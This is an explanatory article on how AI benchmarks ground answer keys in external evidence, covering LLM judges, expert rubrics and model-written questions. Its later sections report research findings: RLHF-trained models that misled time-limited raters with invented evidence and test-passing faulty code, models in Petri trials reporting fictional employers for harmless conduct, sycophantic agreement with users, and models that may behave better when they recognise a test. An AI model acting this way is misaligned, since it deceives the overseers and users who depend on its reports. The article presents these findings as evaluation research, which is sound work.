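# Grounding in AI benchmarks: checking test items against external evidence, and how automatically generated benchmarks do it

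## What makes a test item grounded

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An item is one question or task, with whatever a scorer needs to mark it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test dataset, in which each entry pairs an input with the desired output. Researchers also call this output the reference, the gold answer or the ground truth. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

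People used to write nearly all test items, but language models now write many of them. The language model that writes the items is called the generator. A verifier, which can be another model or an ordinary program, checks each item before it enters the benchmark. A judge is a language model that grades the answers of the models under test. A builder can use the same model for all three roles and produce a benchmark without anyone checking its answers against external evidence.

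A test item is grounded when external evidence, meaning something outside model-written text, can settle whether an answer is right. The score on an ungrounded item depends only on how the answer reads to a judge.

### One request, two items

One example is the request "Summarise the risks of this drug", where the drug is Divigel, an estradiol gel that women apply to the thigh to treat menopausal hot flushes.

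In the ungrounded version, a judge receives a model's summary and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10 for clarity, completeness and usefulness. Suppose the summary has three fluent paragraphs on skin irritation, breast tenderness and the importance of talking to a doctor. The judge can check them only against what it learned about estrogen in training. It may detect that cancer is missing, but it may also give a 9, and nothing in the item would show that the score is wrong. Such omissions are a known concern. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* cites work by Ying and colleagues, who had ChatGPT summarise drug labels and found that the summaries were readable and informative but needed careful checks for missing safety-critical content.

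For the grounded version, the builder uses the drug's official US label. Manufacturers submit these labels and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them, according to *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Sections such as "Boxed Warnings" and "Warnings and Precautions" set out the risks. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) for Divigel has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about endometrial cancer in women with a uterus who take estrogen without a progestogen. It lists eight contraindications (conditions that rule the drug out), including a history of breast cancer, stroke or blood clots. Further down, it reports a two- to fourfold increase in gallbladder disease requiring surgery. The builder turns these entries into a checklist. A summary earns a point for each entry it covers and loses one for each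 risk it invents. A judge may still do the marking, but it now answers narrow questions, such as whether the summary mentions endometrial cancer, and anyone who doubts the verdict can check the label.

The request is identical in both versions. Whether an item is grounded depends on the whole item, including its scoring, so it cannot be judged from the question's wording alone. The builder still has to make some choices when using the label. Its warnings fill 21 subsections, one of which concerns smoking before the gel has dried, and the builder has to decide whether that warning counts as much as the one about cancer.

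### Kinds of external evidence

A label is a document. Builders also use other kinds of evidence, and each can settle some things and not others.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What a named source contains, such as which cancer a boxed warning names | Whether the source is right |
| Structured data (databases, tables) | Recorded facts, counts and comparisons, such as how many contraindications a database holds for a drug | Facts that nobody entered |
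| Program runs and proof checks | Whether code gave the required output on the inputs tried; whether every step of a formal proof follows | Whether the tests, or the formal statement, capture what the question meant |
| Later events | Whether a predicted event happened by a given date | Whether the prediction was well reasoned or lucky |
| Expert measurement | The value of a quantity under stated conditions, such as strokes per 10,000 women in a trial | Whether the value holds under other conditions |

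The last row matters for Divigel because the stroke figures on its label come from a trial of a daily estrogen tablet, and the label cautions that their relevance to other doses, products and routes of administration is unknown. A test item can therefore have a firm answer key if it asks what the trial measured, but not if it asks how many strokes the gel causes.

The choice between a document and a database can matter as much as the choice to use evidence at all. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) sampled three uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs in PrimeKG, a database that stores medical facts as links between drugs and diseases, then searched for the same facts in prose. The drugs' Wikipedia articles named 20.3% of the uses and 9.8% of the contraindications, while FDA labels documented both equally. The low percentages partly reflect strict matching (a mention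 of "liver disease" did not count for cirrhosis), but the same rule applied to both sides of the comparison. A builder who grounded the drug-risk item in Wikipedia would have a checklist that missed many of the dangers, and a model that named one of them could lose a point because the grader treated it as invented.

### From highlighted passages to model-written items

Some benchmarks stored evidence with each item before models began writing test items. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each, and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. For "What causes precipitation to fall?" the key is the word "gravity", at a marked place in a passage on meteorology. All 107,785 keys are taken directly from the passages in this way. *FEVER*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues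 (2018), used claims instead of questions. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. In a separate round, they labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that justified either of the first two verdicts. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county needs sentences from two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's rank. The annotators missed some of the evidence. When experts searched all of Wikipedia for a 1% sample of the claims, without a suggested time limit, they found that the regular annotators had recorded 72% of the usable sentences. In the contest that followed, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers had people check new evidence found by the competing systems and added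 the valid evidence to the test set.

Human-written tests then ran into several problems. One was saturation, where scores get so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates models. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues' own model scored 51.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the key, against 86.8 for people. Another team reached 70.3 within about four months, and *NewsQA* (2016) reported 77.8 for the best published model before the end of the year. A decade later, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks. Human-written tests also take time and money. At SQuAD's rates, one pass over its 23,215 paragraphs takes roughly 1,550 hours and costs $14,000, and that pays for general readers rather than specialists. Public tests also leak into training data, which *Are Large Language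 Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares to giving a student the exam questions beforehand. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, cite both human effort and leakage as reasons to have models write the questions from documents. An average run with their most expensive model, covering both writing and testing, cost $16. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, also cite saturation, and they automate the search for source data as well. A new question about an old web page only partly avoids leakage, because the models were probably trained on the page.

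### Three questions inside one word

When builders call an item grounded, they may mean that the evidence supports the answer key, that answering requires the evidence, or that the tested model bases its answer on the evidence. A benchmark can have any one of these properties without the others.

A grounding check tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer key, or a claim in an answer. This standard is stricter than truth. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a Wikipedia sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. The sentence does not settle whether the claim is true, because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators were told to choose "not enough information", although most people would call the claim refuted. The researchers checked 227 of their own items and found only 4 with a wrong label. Most of the faulty items had the right label but too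 little evidence to support it.

An item has evidence dependence if nobody can answer it correctly without its evidence. Majurski and Matuszek show an item that a model wrote from a passage about the French campaigns of 1756 and 1757 in North America. It asks in which of four years French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, and its key is 1757. The passage fully supports the key, but a model could also answer correctly without the passage, either by knowing colonial history or by guessing, which works one time in four. This is not a defect for Majurski and Matuszek, who want to measure what models know about a field, but it would be a serious one in a test of reading.

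Test items can be answerable without their evidence even when a benchmark is designed to prevent this. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write questions about 700 FDA drug labels. For questions that combine two sections, it filtered out any that a single section could answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still got 51.5% of the two-section questions right without the label. It got 46.1% with the full label, partly because it declined to answer about three in ten questions, and 80.5% with only the exact passages. The passages help, but about half of these items do not strictly need them. *Twists and Turns* (2026), a test of memory over long exploratory tasks, asks a verifier whether the marked evidence is both sufficient and necessary, a check that removed 4.4% of its items. Experiments would be needed to show whether the verifier's judgments of necessity match what models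 can do without the evidence.

An item can depend on its source even when the source doesn't support its key. Suppose an item asks for the largest daily amount of Divigel gel, and the generator writes "1.25 mg" as the key. The label gives 1.25 grams of gel, which contain 1.25 mg of estradiol. Few people could answer without the label, but the label contradicts the key. A model that reads the label and answers "1.25 grams" is marked wrong even though its answer matches the evidence. The key error rate is the share of items whose key is wrong, missing or not unique. It has to be checked separately from the link to the source. In one of the benchmarks that Xiong, Wu and colleagues built, which covers visual detail, all 50 items that reviewers sampled passed for correspondence with their evidence, while only 96% of the full 200 passed for correctness. The wrong keys may all lie outside the sample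 of 50, but the two figures measure different things either way.

Even when the answer key is correct and the item requires its evidence, a model can reach the right answer some other way. On FEVER, the best early system chose the right verdict for 50.9% of claims, but its score fell to 31.9% when Thorne and colleagues also required it to return the right sentences. With three equally common verdicts, guessing alone earns about 33% when only the verdict is scored. Luck doesn't explain all of the 19-point drop, because the annotators had missed some valid sentences and a system that found one of those got no credit. FDA labels pose the same difficulty because they repeat key facts across sections, so a model can cite a valid passage that is not the one recorded for the item.

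### Grounded does not mean true

A source can change after a test item is written, so an item may be supported by one version and not the next. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Divigel as of April 2025 carries a boxed warning that names cardiovascular disorders, probable dementia, breast cancer and endometrial cancer. *FDA approves label changes for first batch of menopausal hormone therapy products* (Clarke, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency approved removing the first three from the boxed warnings of Divigel and five other hormone products. An item that asks whether the boxed warning mentions stroke, with "yes" as its key, was right in 2025 and is wrong now. Stroke still appears among the contraindications and ordinary warnings, so "yes" remains the right key for an item that asks whether the label mentions stroke at all. Even figures from a finished trial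 changed. The older label gives 45 strokes per 10,000 women-years on estrogen against 33 on placebo, and the newer one gives 45 against 34, so a scorer that requires an exact match with "33" will now penalise a model for reading the current label correctly.

Adding a date to the question, as in "According to the label revised in April 2025", keeps the answer key from changing. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues similarly released FDARxBench as a frozen snapshot with identifiers for each label, so that later versions can track revisions. But a dated key only establishes what is on the label. The gel was the same in both years, and the FDA attributed the change to a comprehensive review of the scientific literature, that is, to a new reading of the evidence on hormone therapy. Less official sources fall further out of date. Rayeed and colleagues cite an audit by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, who found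 that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had no update within a year of an FDA safety warning. A benchmark built on those outdated pages would pass every grounding check but mark the safer answer wrong.

### Whether the score measures what it claims to

Even if every answer key is supported, current and true, a benchmark's total score can still be weak evidence of the ability it is named for. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They break a benchmark down into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems,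 the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

Grounding ensures little more than that an item matches its evidence. GSM8K's items also test reading comprehension and basic arithmetic, so a wrong answer may not reflect a failure of reasoning. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same sort, scores dropped significantly, probably because the originals had leaked. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they object to treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Such overgeneralization is common. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts the naive reading of scores in language-model research with the conditions psychologists have worked out for the same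 inference. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The question is more pressing for model-written items, because a generator can produce thousands of well-supported questions that nobody needs answered. In the review, 31.2% of benchmarks drew items from language models, and Bean and colleagues advise builders to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. One question rejected for FDARxBench was whether the painkiller Zorvolex causes cancer in mice in the long term. By the FDA reviewers' standard, it was of little use because the answer was unlikely to affect a decision about the drug. They preferred a question about how food changes the drug's absorption. Drug labels cover both topics, so checking the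 questions against the label would not have shown the builders which one to keep.

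## What ungrounded tasks reward

An ungrounded item still produces a score. A program inserts the question and one or two answers into a prompt and sends it to the judge. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt's instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation, then a letter for the better answer or for a tie. The program extracts the letter, and a model's score is its share of wins. When there is only one answer, the judge grades it and the program averages the grades.

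Accuracy is on that list, but the judge can only check it against what it learned in training. The claim that Divigel's boxed warning mentions stroke is right for the 2025 label and wrong for the 2026 one. A judge that is given only the question and the answer gets the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. A more capable judge has the same problem unless it learned the newer label in training.

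*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes one such case, in which a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough to determine the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the error.

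They then measured the effect on a larger set of labelled claims, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the source made far more difference than using the most expensive judge instead of the cheapest, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much.

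### What a judge can see

Without a source, the judge has to go by what is visible in the text. Length is one such feature, and a prompt that asks for depth and detail partly rewards it by design. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) lists length, order and tone among the factors that earlier research found to bias judges. It also cites Feuer and colleagues, who found that judges often ignore correctness when they assess quality. Judges probably reward confidence too, because they can mark down a hedge but can't easily tell a confident invention from a confident fact.

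Familiar text also has an advantage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research in which judges recognised and favoured their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to the text's familiarity as well as to the model family that wrote it. The paper also reports that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, but it warns against taking a judge's consistency as evidence of quality. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

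Many judges are also inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on a sample of 5,000 prompts and their responses. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers seem strong when rated alone. A benchmark scored this way has trouble separating a good model from a slightly better one.

### When the judge does not know the answer

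A judge's own answer to a question can also affect its grading, and Krumdick and colleagues measured by how much. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, and collected answers from six models. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and an answer with any error counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

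Five of the six models then judged with no reference answer, with a reference they had each written themselves, and with one written by a person. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance alone, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

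They also split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly when it took the test. The table gives kappa for picking the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got right, human reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
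| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, a judge does much worse on questions it can't answer itself. Giving it its own answer as the reference can lower its performance further, because it then in effect marks answers by whether they share its mistake. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it got wrong fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was given its own answers. Judges were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, and a human reference narrowed that gap.

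The judges in this experiment are old, and current models would get far more of these questions right. But the result depends on how hard the questions are for the judge. Builders who want to test the strongest models look for questions those models get wrong, and a judge of similar strength will often get them wrong too.

Human references helped because they were correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, GPT-4o references that people had checked gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human references and above the 0.46 for no reference. References that people had deliberately made wrong gave 0.21. Incorrect references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers, and the researchers found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 they reviewed.

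### Training against approval

These biases matter more when developers use the scores to improve a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what this training does when the raters have little time. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages. Raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

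After training, the models were better at convincing the subjects but no better at the tasks. The rate at which subjects accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had an answer key that the raters didn't see. If they had measured only approval, they would have concluded that the training had improved the models.

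Kumar and colleagues found a related effect without any training. They had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback, while a program counted how many of the task's constraints each answer met. First drafts met 84% of the constraints. Revisions met 70% when the judge couldn't see the task, 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it received an exact list of the failures. The drop was nearly as large in a less extreme condition, where the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. On arithmetic, the drop was within noise, and most of the researchers' advance numerical predictions failed, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to other tasks.

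### Research ideas before and after the work

Human experts can make the same kind of mistake when they rate something whose results don't exist yet. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea about language processing. Of these ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

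| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and the difference in decline was largest for excitement and effectiveness. For effectiveness, reviewers first predicted whether a method would work and later looked at experiments that had tried it.

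With one average score per idea, the final differences are not statistically significant, so the results don't show that the human ideas were better. Four of the five differences are significant when every review counts as a separate observation, but several reviews of one project are hardly independent. The stronger finding is that the early ratings were poor predictors of the later ones. Correlations between the two were mostly weak, and for the AI ideas, excitement before the work correlated negatively with excitement after it.

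The later scores are also human opinions, so this is only partly a comparison with external evidence. Reviewers saw results and code, but they still had to judge what was exciting. Poor execution of the AI ideas is a possible alternative explanation, but it doesn't seem to be the main one, since reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality.

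Running such an experiment takes thousands of hours, so most tests of research judgement assess only the proposal. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' assessments. They had 12 models judge whether the proposed methods were sound. The models often passed weak proposals, and a stricter prompt mostly made them reject sound ones instead.

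### TASTE and the problem of expert disagreement

If experts' first impressions are unreliable, a benchmark builder can try to keep only the more reliable ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this to test whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers covering each prompt. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

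At first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs where a researcher with that level of confidence scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and it uses that researcher's preference as the answer key.

Baig and colleagues estimate human performance on those pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the key's author, then checked which proposal scored higher. A more conventional comparison, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

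The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs, and the others ranged from about 41% to chance or slightly above it. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Fable 5 scored 48% with low reasoning effort, which suggests that extra thinking helps it. General progress in AI has not produced steady gains on this test. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

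Some of the errors came from models judging proposals by how well they answered the prompt. The rubric told human researchers not to focus on this. Models saw the same rubric, but in pairs written for the same prompt, how well a proposal answered it still seemed to drive 42% of their predictions. Removing the prompt improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

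A high score is harder to interpret, because no one carried out the proposals and the key records only what a confident researcher preferred. Si and colleagues' results give reason to doubt how well that preference predicts good research. A model that disagreed with the key might have worse judgement or might have spotted something the researchers missed, and the benchmark can't distinguish these. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that *TASTE* allowed people only about ten minutes per proposal, including reading and discussion, which the paper's timetable confirms. That seems short for forming a considered view of a research plan, and the 77% may reflect haste as much as the limits of expertise.

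TASTE is still a reasonable design for a narrower purpose. It directly measures how often a model would agree with these researchers, which matters to a developer who wants to use the model in place of their quick feedback.

### Seven evaluators with one opinion

A cheaper response to expert disagreement is to simulate the experts. *Sycamore* (Nguyen, van den Brandt and Gehlenborg, 2026) tried this on Geranium, a search engine for charts of genomic data. Users can search by text, image or specification (the code that defines a chart). Seven human experts had already tested Geranium and generally preferred searching by image.

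The researchers had a language model play seven evaluators, each with the generic role of a genomics researcher. All seven ranked specification first, image second and text last, and gave nearly the same reasons. They confidently named particular genome builds and bin sizes, and none declined to answer. A reader who didn't know about the human study could easily take their agreement for strong evidence.

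Another seven evaluators had to base their claims on excerpts from interviews with real genomics experts, cite the person interviewed, and abstain when they found no relevant excerpt. Four preferred specification and three preferred images, and each abstained on 6 to 9 of its 13 turns. This was closer to the human result but did not match it. The grounded evaluators also had more varied roles, such as biologist and software engineer, so the interviews may not fully explain the variety. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison preliminary.

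When scores aren't grounded in external evidence, averaging seven runs of one model with the same prompt reduces random variation but not the bias they share. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

### Tests of behaviour

For some items, such as those testing whether a model flatters its users or would deceive them to avoid being shut down, no document could hold the answer. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write the questions for such tests, producing 154 datasets. For a typical dataset, one model wrote statements that a person with a given trait would agree or disagree with, and another filtered out the poor ones. The researchers then asked the tested model whether it agreed with each remaining statement.

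Human agreement with the labels replaced a conventional answer key. Crowdworkers read samples and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Their agreement is good evidence that answering "yes" to a statement expresses, for example, a desire for power, but much weaker evidence that a model that answers "yes" would seek power if it had the chance.

The sycophancy tests had a firmer basis because scoring them didn't require knowing the right opinion. A simulated user described themselves, including their politics or field, and then asked the model for its opinion on a disputed question. The researchers could count how often the model's answer matched the user's stated view, and check whether the answer changed for a different user. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models matched the user more than 90% of the time.

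Multiple-choice answers reveal little about longer interactions, and Anthropic later released two tools that generate whole conversations. In Petri (October 2025), a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model plays the user and invents the results of any tools, the tested model responds, and a judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception. In the first trials, some of the 14 models tested reported their fictional employers for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. They seemed to respond more to the scenario's resemblance to a scandal story than to any actual harm. A judge could make the same mistake if it scores a transcript by that resemblance.

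Bloom (December 2025) starts from a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios meant to bring it out, and reports how often it appears. Anthropic checked its judges against human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, meaning it ranked the transcripts in much the same order as people did. This supports using the judge in place of human readers, but a judge that matches human scores will also match them when people misread a transcript.

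Anthropic also tested Bloom on models it had instructed to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished these from the ordinary model for nine of ten oddities. Of all these checks, this one comes closest to having an answer key, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted. Behaviour that arises by itself in training may be harder to find than behaviour planted on purpose.

Realism is a separate problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Version 2.0 of Petri, from January 2026, added a filter that screens the auditor's moves for signs of artificiality. Such a filter can make a scenario more convincing, but only records from real use could settle whether the tested model would do the same thing with a real user.

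### What a checkable-only policy would miss

One response to these problems is to test only tasks that have an answer key. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its automated alignment researchers, agents that try to fix one safety failure at a time. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so a person's flawed judgement can't let an error through. That is a good reason to start with such work, but someone still has to decide which failures matter and whether the benchmark captures them. TASTE was built to study decisions of this kind.

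The evidence against judges is also limited, because Krumdick and colleagues chose questions with one right answer and left out MT-Bench requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Much of what a benchmark builder wants to measure in a blog post is its appeal to readers, and a judge that predicts readers' preferences well measures that fairly. The same score is misleading when it is reported as evidence of accuracy.

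Much expert work requires both checkable facts and judgment. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, a 2026 study of Thai bar-exam essays, includes an answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The reason it gives for the lowest mark is that the candidate left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. Three language models identified the same omission and gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Graders can check which section applies by consulting the law, but neither the law nor the closeness of the models' scores can settle how many marks to deduct for the omission. Leaving such essays out of benchmarks would avoid the disagreement, but the benchmarks would then never test legal writing.

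### Reference answers and rubrics from experts

A partial remedy is to have experts write down what a good answer contains before anyone scores one. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this for 11 professional tasks in nine fields, including summaries of legal cases and clinical notes. Experts designed or validated a rubric for each task, and each of the 1,050 samples has a human-written reference answer. The legal rubric alone took more than ten hours of expert time.

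To score a case summary, one model extracts what the summary says about each of the 26 rubric items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. A second model compares each extract with the matching part of the expert's reference. Precision is the share of items where the reference supports what the summary says, and recall is the share where the summary covers what the reference contains. The final score, F1, combines the two and is high only if both are high.

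The best of the 11 models tested averaged 26.8%, although models produced some content for more than 67% of the required items. The models had learned what a professional document should look like, but they filled many sections with wrong facts. A judge with only a list of expected headings could have scored these documents highly.

The scoring still relies on models. Ruan and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the judge partly because it agreed closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash (kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks). Agreement between two models is weaker support than agreement with experts, as the seven identical rankings in Sycamore illustrate. But comparing two short extracts is easier than grading a whole brief, and a person can check any single comparison. Scoring answers claim by claim against source documents takes the same idea further.

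A reference can also make a judge less precise. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. A good summary can select different facts from the reference, and the judge apparently treated these differences as errors. Rubrics partly avoid this problem by listing only what an answer must contain. They work best where professionals agree on the essentials, as lawyers mostly do about what belongs in a case summary.

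Rubrics don't make a judge impartial. *ProfBench* (2025) uses experts' criteria for tasks in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, but still needed ways to stop judges from favouring answers by particular companies' models. Most of its criteria (62.9%) concern reasoning, so a judge has to decide whether an argument is sound, not just look for a fact.

Adding more judges may not help much, because judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper kind of grading model on several sets of rubric-scored answers. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the cheaper model made 92 errors. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. The median of the three judges' verdicts never beat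 the most accurate single judge, though that judge had an advantage because the researchers picked it using the same data.

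## Writing questions from source documents

A correct reference answer makes a judge far more accurate, but experts take a long time to write one. Builders can get answer keys faster by giving the generator a source text and asking for questions that the text answers. The key then comes from the text instead of the generator's memory, so a program or a person can check the key against the text. Most builders who work this way choose and split the documents, have a model pick topics and write items with quotations as evidence, filter out the items that fail a check, and remove duplicates, in roughly that order.

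### Why the generator has an advantage

The method relies on questions being easier to write from a source than to answer without one. A generator with a textbook paragraph in view only has to turn it into a question and an answer. The tested model sees just the question, so it has to recall the fact or work it out. Majurski and Matuszek compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.

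In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 relevant Wikipedia articles to write questions from and hid the articles from the tested models. The questions had to make sense without the article, and the article had to confirm the answers. ChatGPT got about 60% of the resulting questions right, compared with more than 97% on an earlier benchmark whose questions a model had written from memory. The articles don't explain the whole gap, because Li and colleagues also searched for topics on which models did badly.

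Searching for low scores can lead to topics with many errors, because a wrong answer key lowers a model's score just as a hard question does. Crowdworkers who checked the AutoBencher items found an error rate of 5% overall, with 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science.

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) measures the generator's advantage more directly. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions from claims in Wikipedia and was then tested on them. It answered 11.1% of the single-step questions correctly without any documents and 80.6% with five retrieved documents. GPT-5, a stronger model, rose from 39.4% to 83.5%.

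Having the source text helps a question generator mostly with facts. This advantage disappears if the tested model also receives the text, and it is small when a question is hard because of the reasoning it requires, since a generator can have every premise and still draw the wrong conclusion. Majurski and Matuszek accept that their method isn't yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

### Choosing and splitting the documents

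Builders choose documents for different reasons. Li and colleagues wanted topics that matter to people, so for factual questions they kept only topics whose Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that makes a benchmark from any set of documents. Its developers wanted text that models had not seen, so they collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025. Do and colleagues found that GPT-5, whose training data ended in September 2024, answered 48.4% of questions with 2024 evidence without looking anything up, but only 30.4% of those with 2025 evidence.

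A program then converts each document to plain text and splits it into passages. Splitting is useful even though many models can read a whole document at once, because it spreads the questions across the document. Majurski and Matuszek mostly use the document's own sections. YourBench splits by meaning. It represents each sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Once a passage reaches a minimum length, the program ends it when the next sentence differs too much in meaning or would make the passage too long. The generator also receives a summary of the whole document, because a table or paragraph may make little sense alone.

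Long documents can supply too many of a benchmark's questions. The source pages for *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of whether models decline questions they can't answer, had a median of two passages each, but one had 64. *DeclineCraft* therefore capped questions at two per passage and ten per page.

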